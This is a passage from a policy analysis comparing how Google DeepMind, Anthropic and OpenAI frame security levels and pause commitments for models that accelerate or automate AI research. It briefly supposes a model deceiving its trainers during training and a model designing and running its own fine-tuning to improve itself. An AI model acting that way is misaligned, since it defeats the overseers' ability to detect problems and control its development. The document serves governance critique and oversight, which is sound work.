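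The rule also doesn't specify whether Google has to match its most secure rival, its least secure rival or something in between. If one rival is at SL2 and another at SL4, a Google model at SL3 exceeds the first and falls short of the second. Google probably wouldn't know its rivals' levels, because companies don't publish them. An approval that relies on this rule should at least name the comparison models and give the evidence about their protection.

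The rule does much less to justify weaker security for a developer in the lead. If nobody else has a model with similar abilities, the leader has no rival's security to match, and the calculation implies that its own security is especially valuable. Google DeepMind could still call lower security adequate for some other reason, because matching is only an example. But it could no longer argue convincingly that its rivals' behaviour made SL4 pointless.

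So the framework does not require Google to reach SL4 when a model reaches the automation level, and the same alternatives apply to SL3 at the acceleration level. This does not show that Google intends to do less. The company could remove much of the doubt about its intentions by promising to adopt SL4 if named rivals did, or by having an outside body confirm its current security level, which would give rivals something to match.

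### What open-weight models change

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model catches up with a Gemini model, there is little benefit in protecting the Gemini model's weights, because a thief can download an equivalent. RAND likewise sees no value in securing individual copies of a model once it is public.

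In the theft example, a developer that publishes its model's weights is equivalent to one with a 100 percent chance of losing them. The chance that nobody else's weights are available then falls to zero, and so does the benefit of Google's security, even if every closed developer reaches SL4. "The entire frontier AI field" would therefore have to include developers that release their weights, for whom protection against theft makes sense only before the release.

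Security still reduces risk until open-weight models catch up. Suppose they reach the same ability six months after Gemini. The chance that someone steals the Gemini model during those six months is about 11 percent if the risk of theft is 20 percent a year, and about 1 percent if it is 2 percent a year. Each new Gemini model opens another such gap, so security remains useful even though its benefit for any one model is temporary.

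A six-month gap could matter more for AI research than for other abilities. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, someone who steals a model could make a year's worth of progress at the old rate in the six months before everyone else has an equivalent one. The gap might also widen if closed developers use their best models to speed up their own research and open-weight developers have nothing comparable.

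Google DeepMind has made it easier to cite public models as a reason for lower security. In version 2.0, it said it might adjust a recommended security level if its model was not meaningfully different from widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Version 3.1 drops that condition and requires only that comparable public models have weaker security. The company can therefore justify lower security by arguing that an ability is already available, however harmful it may be.

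The newer argument makes sense if the public model is equivalent. But similar scores on general tests are not enough to show that two models would be equally useful for AI research. The acceleration level's definition doesn't help either, since a newly released open-weight model has no record of use. Assessors would have to compare the models directly on research tasks, using similar tools and computing power.

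### Efforts to agree on common standards

RAND's levels already give companies a common vocabulary, and others are trying to turn them into more detailed standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of a standard that aims to protect data centres against the most capable states with as little loss of productivity as possible. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the original scale, proposes a national effort to reach that level in the United States. Both projects go beyond the SL4 that Google DeepMind recommends, but they could make SL4 easier to achieve by developing hardware and methods that several companies can use.

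The Frontier Model Forum, which Google founded in 2023 with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, is the industry's own organisation for this kind of cooperation. Google DeepMind cites the forum's technical reports among the influences on version 3.1. Members also exchange information about threats and weaknesses under a 2025 agreement. This can help all of them improve their defences, but the agreement doesn't commit anyone to SL3 or SL4. Even if it did, it wouldn't cover developers outside the forum, including the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models.

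Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and then its chief executive, made a more ambitious proposal in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The rules could apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed.

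This would address part of the collective-action problem, since a competitor could not gain an advantage in the American market by refusing to join. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if necessary. But under his proposal, the body would only encourage strong internal cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff. The mandatory test would cover the model, which could pass even if its weights were poorly protected. To solve the problem that Google DeepMind describes, the body would also have to inspect developers' security and set a minimum level.

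Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 and had discussed it with the White House, European officials and competing laboratories, according to Deutscher's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported two days after the proposal that he and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI broadly agreed on outside testing and a single US-led system of standards. Their agreement makes it harder for any of the three companies to claim that its main rivals would refuse to cooperate. They could still disagree about the details, including the required security level, which would be expensive to meet.

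On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. A statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), calls for international agreement on four principles: people should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

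Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

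Hassabis, now the company's chair after stepping down as chief executive in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), welcomed Burnham's statement. He shared it online and wrote that human oversight and evolving safety and security standards were essential as AI development accelerates, according to the Chinese news report *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (凤凰网, 2026). He added that he looked forward to working with governments.

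Burnham's statement does not mention model weights or a security level. Its principle of keeping AI away from bad actors implies protection against theft, but a standard set anywhere from SL2 to SL5 could satisfy it. If the institute's standards include a minimum level for models that automate AI research and a way for outsiders to verify it, Google DeepMind could use them to check whether the field has adopted SL4. Without both, each company would still have to guess how well the others protect their models.

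## Whether the framework requires a pause

A Gemini model could reach an AI research threshold before Google DeepMind has matching safeguards or security. In 2024, the company wrote that it would then stop until these were ready or take other steps to the same end, but the current framework contains no such statement. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can keep training the model in most circumstances, but must not release it or use it to automate AI research until a governance body approves.

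### The hold wording in each version

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* has the firmest wording on pausing. The company weakened that wording nine months later and removed it in *Version 3.0* (2025).

| Version | What Google DeepMind wrote about a hold | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | The company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" | A model reaches the alert threshold before suitable safeguards are ready |
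| 2.0 | The response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until the company can apply adequate safeguards | A model reaches the alert threshold and the available safeguards may not be enough |
| 3.0 and 3.1 | Nothing | – |

Version 1.0 allowed additional protocols as an alternative to a pause, but this gave Google DeepMind only limited room to continue, because either course had to meet the same two conditions. The company would not let a model reach a critical capability level without appropriate security, or deploy one at that level without appropriate safeguards. Its example of an additional protocol was a more precise test, which could justify continuing if it showed that the model was further from the critical level than it had seemed. If the test confirmed that the model was close, the company would have had to finish the security work before the model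 reached that level, or stop.

Version 1.0 also had weaknesses. Google DeepMind described the whole framework as exploratory. It had not yet decided which security level went with which threshold, so "appropriate" had no fixed meaning. The hold on deployment also did not cover the company's own use of a model, so Google could have withheld a model from release while still using it for research. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped write version 1.0, confirmed in a reply to Stein-Perlman's *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024) that "deployment" meant external deployment unless otherwise stated.

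In version 2.0, Google DeepMind made the hold optional by replacing "would" with "may", and removed the statement of its purpose. The new wording allowed a response plan under which training continued with inadequate security. The company also made the entire framework, including the process that might lead to a hold, partly conditional on its rivals' actions. It wrote that its adoption of these protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

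Google DeepMind removed both the hold and that condition in version 3.0. The removal of the hold looks deliberate, because the company kept the milder sentence that followed it in version 2.0 almost unchanged. That sentence described what the company might do if a model was still "quite distant" from a critical level.

The company has not explained why. When it announced version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it now described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", meaning rules for deciding when a model's risk is low enough to proceed. It may have thought these rules were better than a vague sentence about holds.

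If so, the replacement takes effect later in a model's development. The old hold could begin at the alert threshold, before the model reached the critical level. Under the current rules, a model is acceptable for further development until an assessment finds that it has reached a critical or tracked level. In the earlier example, the critical level was 900 units of effective compute, and the tests had to give a warning by 150. If a model had reached 200 units with its security work unfinished, version 1.0 would have called for a hold or closer testing. Under version 3.1, the company should be preparing a response plan, but it may keep training up to 900 units while the security work is incomplete.

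### What has to be in place at a critical level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets two conditions for accepting the risk of a model that has reached either AI research threshold. Its deployment safeguards must have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level, and its weights must be secure enough. The first condition is "required only for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, not further development".

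| What Google wants to do with the model | Adequate deployment safeguards | Adequate security for the weights | Approval beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it outside the company | Required | Required | Required |
| Use it to automate AI research | Required | Required | Required |
| Use it for low-risk work inside Google | Not required | Required | None stated |
| Train it further | Not required | Required | None stated |

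If the governance body rejected the safety case for the research agent, managers could not run it across the Gemini teams. That would be a substantial restriction, because a laboratory that had doubled its pace with the agent would return to roughly its old speed. But engineers could keep training the model behind the agent, make it more capable, and submit a new safety case later.

Google DeepMind has a good reason to exempt some development, because alignment training, one of the safeguards it lists for these thresholds, is itself further development. A company that stopped all training might be unable to make the model safe enough to use. But the exemption also covers training that makes a model better at AI research, and Google DeepMind could have exempted only training that makes a model safer.

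METR gives two reasons a developer might need to halt training. Someone could steal a dangerous model if its weights are poorly protected, and developers can detect and address some problems, such as a model that deceives them, only during training. Google DeepMind's conditions for further development deal with theft but not with deception. If a model reached the acceleration level and showed signs of deceiving its trainers, the conditions would still allow further training as long as its weights were secure.

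It can also be hard to tell development from deployment. If a model designs its own next round of fine-tuning, writes the code and runs it, an engineer could call this further development, which needs no safety case. But the model is also automating AI research, which counts as high-risk internal deployment. The work should be treated as deployment, because otherwise the exemption for development would cover the activity that most worries the company, a model improving itself.

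That leaves security as the only condition that could stop training. Google DeepMind would have to stop only if it concluded that its own security was inadequate, which it could do, especially after a break-in. But it may also judge its security adequate when it falls below the recommended level.

Even then, the restriction might not extend to the next model. A new Gemini model trained from scratch counts as a different model and has reached no threshold when its training begins. On a literal reading, the company could start training a more capable successor under the same security even if it could not justify developing the current model further. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, and a sensible assessor would not accept it. Version 1.0 did not have this gap, because it aimed to keep any model from reaching a critical level without appropriate security.

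### Do the acceptance rules amount to a promise to pause?

In its December 2025 comparison, METR counted Google DeepMind among nine companies whose policies have conditions for halting deployment and among eight with conditions for halting development. It quoted the acceptance rules in version 3.0 as evidence for both. This reading is understandable, because a company that lists conditions for continuing presumably means to stop when it fails to meet them.

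METR's classification is sound for deployment. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, deployments that need approval "take place only after" the governance body gives it, which amounts to a hold even though the company doesn't use that word.

The evidence that the framework requires a pause in development is much weaker. METR's quotation of the AI research rule stops before the sentence that exempts further development from the deployment condition. A reader who sees only the quotation would think that inadequate safeguards could halt training, when only inadequate security could. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also introduced its conditions for accepting the risk with "if, for example", so it could have met none of them and still accepted the risk.

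Google DeepMind deleted "for example" in version 3.1, so METR's classification fits the current version better than the one METR reviewed. The company did not include this deletion in its list of changes, although it may be the most important change to the acceptance rules. It has little effect on development, however, because under the security condition the company can still judge its protection adequate on grounds it chooses.

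Google DeepMind also writes that it will deem a model acceptable for further development "if" the conditions hold, not "only if" they do. Strictly, this means that meeting the conditions is enough to continue, but it leaves open what happens otherwise. The company used "only after" for deployments and could have used it for development too. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates that is also on METR's list, likewise makes development depend on security, but it states that further development of the model's capabilities "must be paused" if the company cannot reach the necessary security level.

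Another passage in version 3.1 says that if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities. The passage doesn't mention stopping anything, although a reader would expect a pause in such a situation. The company may have assumed that its other rules would already have blocked the model's release, but a model still in training could pose such a risk too.

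Google has a clearer duty under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which it has signed and which METR also quotes. Signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures before proceeding. The company still decides for itself what is acceptable, but because the code explicitly makes development conditional on that decision, an employee who believed that training should stop would have a better argument under the code than under the framework.

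On balance, version 3.1 requires Google DeepMind to delay release and high-risk internal use until it approves them. It implies a hold on further training if the company finds its own security inadequate. It contains no promise to pause AI development when a model reaches the acceleration level or the automation level. METR's list is a year old and predates large changes elsewhere, including the overhaul of Anthropic's policy that Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

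### Whether anything slows the research itself

All of these rules concern particular models and particular uses. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recognised in version 2.0 of the framework that this might not be enough. Under the heading "Broader approach to ML R&D risks", it wrote that it was researching further measures to help institutions keep up and aimed to address the issue in future versions.

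Google DeepMind has not addressed the issue in the two versions since. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no section on future work and propose no measure of this kind, although version 3.1 still lists structural risk among the dangers. The research may be continuing, but the company no longer publicly commits to dealing with the problem in the framework.

The omission matters because decisions that are each safe could still add up to an unsafe pace. Suppose AI makes research on new capabilities four times as fast and research on safety twice as fast. After a year, the laboratory would have made what used to be four years' worth of progress on capabilities but only two years' worth on safety. Every research agent might have had an excellent safety case, since each case would concern whether that agent could do severe harm and whether the safeguards would stop it. Google DeepMind could count the widening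 gap as a structural risk in any of those cases, but it has no rule for how large a gap is too large.

To control the pace of research, the company could cap the share of its computing budget that AI agents control, set a minimum time between generations of models, or reserve a fixed share of automated research for safety. It has proposed none of these. Its existing rules may slow research as a side effect, because safety cases take time to write and SL4 would burden a laboratory. But once the company met those requirements, it could let research accelerate as much as it liked.

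The framework also has no further threshold for continued acceleration. The names "acceleration level 1" and "automation level 1" leave room for a level 2, and versions 1.0 and 2.0 listed higher critical levels as possible future work, but the company has not defined any for AI research. A laboratory progressing at ten times its old pace would therefore face the same requirements as one progressing at twice its old pace, except that the faster one would have to prepare safety cases for new models more often.

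Google DeepMind may have concluded that one company can do little about this. If Google slowed down and its rivals did not, legislators and safety researchers would gain little extra time. That would be a reason to leave the matter to governments or to a common body like the one Hassabis proposed, which could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. The company has not given this explanation. It would also be incomplete, because Google's own safety researchers would benefit from a slower pace at Google whatever its rivals did.

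The gap has had little practical effect so far, because Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon. It would matter as soon as an assessment found significant acceleration.

### Should the company have kept the option open?

Google DeepMind's clearest defence of flexibility dates from version 1.0. Stein-Perlman had complained that the company often wrote "aim" in that document but never "commit". He wanted companies to make firm commitments as well as describe what they expected to do, and to distinguish clearly between the two. Shah replied that the company preferred to try the framework for a while and fix any problems, because the science was at an early stage and best practice would change. He added that he was glad the company's leaders took commitments seriously and thought carefully about which ones to make.

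Experience since then gives this argument some support. Gemini 3 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level, so an automatic hold at every alert would have delayed it with no obvious benefit. If three out of four alerts were false and each hold lasted two months, the company would lose six months to false alarms for every hold it needed. Tests for AI research may produce many false alarms, because models can score well on short tasks long before they can run a research project.

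A company can also hold a model back without having promised to. Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to an AFP story in Digital Journal. This shows that Google will sometimes accept a commercial cost to be cautious. But its concern was hacking, and it restricted only the model's release. Stopping work on a model that was speeding up Google's own research would cost the company much more.

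A pause may not be the right response. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post doubted that any laboratory could resist using models that can do AI research, because competition would be so intense. Another agreed, but argued that laboratories could reduce the risk without giving up such models. He guessed that careful use of existing methods could keep the risk below 5 percent, but that getting it below 1 percent would probably take stronger measures. If he is right, whether a pause is needed depends on how much risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind has not set a figure.

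The case for a binding rule is that it would stop training while people disagree, and those who want to resume would have to show that doing so is safe. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether to pause when its newest model was most useful and its rivals were probably close behind. Without a rule, training would continue while managers argued. If AI had already doubled the pace of research, three months of argument would allow as much progress as six months did before.

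A discretionary hold is also of little use to anyone else, because a rival willing to pause if Google did cannot count on Google to do so. A published promise to pause if named competitors did the same would make coordination easier without requiring Google to stop alone.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a promise to pause could be legally binding. This makes a firm promise more valuable to the public but also riskier for the company, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

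Uncertainty about tests and safeguards is a good reason not to require a hold for every alert, but a weaker reason to drop the hold altogether, because version 1.0 already allowed for that uncertainty. It let Google DeepMind choose between a hold and closer testing, as long as no model reached a critical level without appropriate security. Now that the company has matched security levels to the thresholds, it could restore that aim and still decide case by case how to meet it.

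## How Anthropic's and OpenAI's pause language compares

Anthropic and OpenAI still write about stopping work on a model, as Google DeepMind did until version 3.0 of its framework. OpenAI has the bluntest rule, which is that if a model can fully automate AI research, the company will "halt further development" until it has decided what safeguards such a model needs. Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. Neither company has clearly promised to stop training when AI has doubled the pace of research and several companies are about equally advanced.

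Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and in November Cotra still described it as the latest version. OpenAI's policy is less settled. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. When OpenAI applied the framework to its Astra model on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI may have replaced the 2025 wording since then, so readers may want to check before relying on it.

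### What OpenAI would halt, and when

AI self-improvement is one of three risk areas in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The company set two thresholds for it:

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
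| Critical | It can fully automate AI research. The sign is either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3. A step of that size would take about four weeks if it took a fifth of the time it did in 2024.

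OpenAI has probably passed the High threshold or is close to it. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If the agents do that work as well as a mid-career engineer would, every researcher already has the equivalent of a good assistant. But the figure doesn't show that research is going four times as fast.

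A doubling of the pace falls between the two thresholds, which are far apart. If the pace of progress doubled every six months, a company would need about eight months to go from two to five times the 2024 pace. In that time, it would make more than two years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The "several months" would begin only once it reached five times the 2024 pace.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, argues that the fivefold sign comes too late because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it counts. That figure is correct if "several months" means about seven, but it falls to 15 months' worth if the phrase means three. OpenAI has not defined the phrase, which the post also criticizes. The post adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5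 (the safety document OpenAI published with that model).

The objection about lateness is weaker against the other sign, a superhuman research agent, because OpenAI could recognise one before the pace had risen fivefold and so halt earlier. But OpenAI would have to decide what "superhuman" means, with no outsider checking. The post proposes a more concrete rule, halting development once a model's time horizon exceeds two months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. An independent body could measure this before a model had sped anything up. Like RE-Bench, though, the measurement would cover only tasks that testers can score, which are not a full sample of research.

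### Specifying safeguards is less than having them

OpenAI's halt lasts until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Suppose a model reaches the Critical threshold in March, and in April OpenAI adopts a standard that requires keeping the weights on an isolated network, which will take a year to build. Under the halt rule alone, development could resume in April, before the network is built.

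OpenAI limits this with a second rule, which requires a model at the Critical level to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as before release. So the company couldn't write a standard and then ignore it. But its leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient and may accept the remaining risk. In the example, leadership could accept temporary protections during the year it takes to build the network.

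The rule also gets weaker as OpenAI prepares better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. Until it did, any model that reached Critical would have automatically triggered a halt. If OpenAI has a standard ready when a model reaches Critical, the halt never begins. That is sensible if the standard is good and the safeguards work, but it means that the commitment to "halt further development" applies only when OpenAI is unprepared and does not guarantee a pause at full automation.

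Events in 2026 tested the framework in another area. On 20 August, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was slowing development and releases over security and alignment concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to meet a Critical threshold, for cybersecurity, and described the safeguards it would need. OpenAI had designated no model as Critical before then, so it stopped training in August even though the rule did not strictly require it to. It described safeguards for a Critical model within weeks of warning that Astra might become one, so a halt that lasts only until safeguards are specified could be short.

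This matters more for AI research than for cyberattacks, because OpenAI is trying to automate AI research. Its first goal in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) is to build an automated AI researcher, use it to work on alignment, and find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. A good enough automated researcher is one of the two signs of the Critical level. OpenAI therefore has equally strong reasons to write the necessary standard early and to write one it can meet.

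OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements in a given area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the update would let OpenAI consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Safety experts were divided over the changes, and several praised OpenAI for publishing the framework at all.

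### Anthropic's old promise to pause

Anthropic used to have the firmest rule of the three companies. According to Williams and Freund, it committed in the first version of its policy in 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. When it revised the policy in October 2024, it still described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

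The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered cases where a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could immediately provide. It allowed the company to use interim measures that gave the same assurance. In the meantime, Anthropic would not train other models of comparable or greater ability. If a model in training turned out to be that capable, Anthropic would pause training until the required security was in place and was sufficient for the model.

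That promise was stronger than OpenAI's in two ways. It lasted until Anthropic had implemented the security, not just described it. It also covered successor models, so the company could not stop work on one model and train a better one under the same weak protection.

Anthropic's old policy also allowed it to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. The promise to pause therefore always depended partly on what competitors did, although Anthropic now describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

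### What Anthropic put in its place

When Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, it argued that society cares about the total risk from all developers. It said that if a careful company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about security against theft. Anthropic applied this reasoning to pausing in general, and admitted that the situation it described had not yet arisen.

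The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. When it reaches its threshold for automated research, it plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from its own models
- assess its models' alignment systematically
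- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programs
- publish its progress, with at least one outside reviewer.

None of these requires a particular level of security or sets a condition for continuing. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), but a research project can finish without making the weights much safer. The stricter standard is in the industry recommendations, under which a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers, its own most privileged employees and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would probably take security of about SL4. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

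Anthropic has committed to delaying "AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations. The first is when it has a model at the threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection.

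A third commitment applies if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

The first commitment never requires Anthropic to fall behind its rivals, because the company may stop delaying once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make its weights secure enough, its rivals would catch up before it finished. It could then end the delay with three months of security work left.

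The second commitment is the closest any of the three companies comes to promising to pause if others do. It would be more useful if the companies could verify each other's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

That lack of information is why the rewrite matters so much. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would pause unless it found that a competitor was being careless. Now it may continue unless it finds that it is clearly ahead or that all its close competitors are careful. So if it can't tell, it may now keep training, whereas before it would have paused. The argument about careless competitors justifies an exception to the pause, but the 2025 policy already had one. It is a much weaker reason to change what happens when Anthropic is unsure.

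Critics also have reason to be suspicious of the timing. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. At that threshold, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, so reaching it would not have caused a pause by itself. But at the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of progress, Anthropic needed protection against state attackers, and could have had to stop training without it.

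### Criticism and Anthropic's reply

Some of the criticism concerns Anthropic's whole strategy, not just the policy. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them argue it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

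Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, drew a similar conclusion from the company's share-listing documents. He read them as showing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and that the core of its business plan was recursive self-improvement, without which it expected to lose to its rivals. If he is right, a pause would halt the work at the center of the plan that investors are funding.

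Anthropic replies that it can still pause, and sometimes does. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to stop development whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so even where its commitments don't apply. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification adds no obligation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the field must slow down enough to get through its most dangerous period. He believes that Anthropic can persuade others to follow by setting an example.

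He could cite Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and that it might extend the delay in January. News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Nolan reports that it pushed back the model's training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the public release and limits on employees' use. Only a delay to training would have been comparable to the old promise.

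Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had caused it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning, so a short pause may hurt a company's standing with investors less than its managers fear.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next. Amodei wants legislation to set a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that leading by example does little good if the example is still "woefully inadequate".

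Google DeepMind has no counterpart to the waiting period. Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and Google DeepMind has not announced anything similar.

### Anthropic has already met its threshold

Anthropic has one threshold for AI research, which it could reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI, with signs that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic measures doubling the same way as in the earlier worked example.

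The words "or expect" make this threshold easier to reach than Google DeepMind's acceleration level, which requires people to have already used a model to speed up progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows the practical effect of this difference by quoting a filing of 10 November 2026, in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

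Anthropic had good reason not to wait for proof. The company acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from its models at the time was low. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version.

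The forecasts behind the determination are not public. METR's evaluators state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A threshold that expected results can meet gives earlier warning than one based on past results, but it is even harder for outsiders to check.

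It is not clear what the determination obliges Anthropic to do. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold. Anthropic doesn't think any released model has crossed it, but expects future models to. The first promise also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it applies only if no competitor will soon have such a model. Clear evidence of that is hard to find because OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

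### The three policies side by side

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, April 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches either AI research threshold | Anthropic has or will soon have a model at its threshold, and is either clearly ahead or has only careful close competitors | High for limits on release; Critical for the halt |
| Release | Stops until a governance body approves | Delayed as needed when the trigger applies | Stops until safeguards are sufficient |
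| Internal use | Use for automating AI research stops until approval | Delayed as needed when the trigger applies | No separate stop at High; needs sufficient safeguards at Critical |
| Training | Implied stop if the company finds its weight security inadequate | Delayed as needed when the trigger applies | Continues at High; halts at Critical |
| Strength of the wording | "Only after" approval for deployment; no verb for stopping training | "Will delay" | "Won't deploy"; "halt" |
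| Main exception | Security may be adequate if it matches that of similar models | No duty to delay if a close competitor lacks strong safeguards | Safeguards may be lower if a competitor lacks comparable ones |
| Who decides | An unnamed governance body | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| What ends the pause | Approval, or security the company considers adequate | A strong safety argument, protection that matches competitors', or the loss of the lead | For the halt, a specified standard; for release, sufficient safeguards |

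Each company can cite a careless competitor as a reason to do less, but their obligations differ. OpenAI must announce that it is lowering its safeguards and keep them stronger than the competitor's. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on the argument that others would create the risk anyway, it must explain in its public report why it is going ahead. If that argument plays a major role, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Google DeepMind can cite other models' security without announcing that it is doing so.

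### If AI has doubled the pace of research

Suppose AI has doubled a company's pace of progress, its model weights have only SL2 protection, and two competitors are a few months behind. Nobody outside those competitors knows how good their safeguards are.

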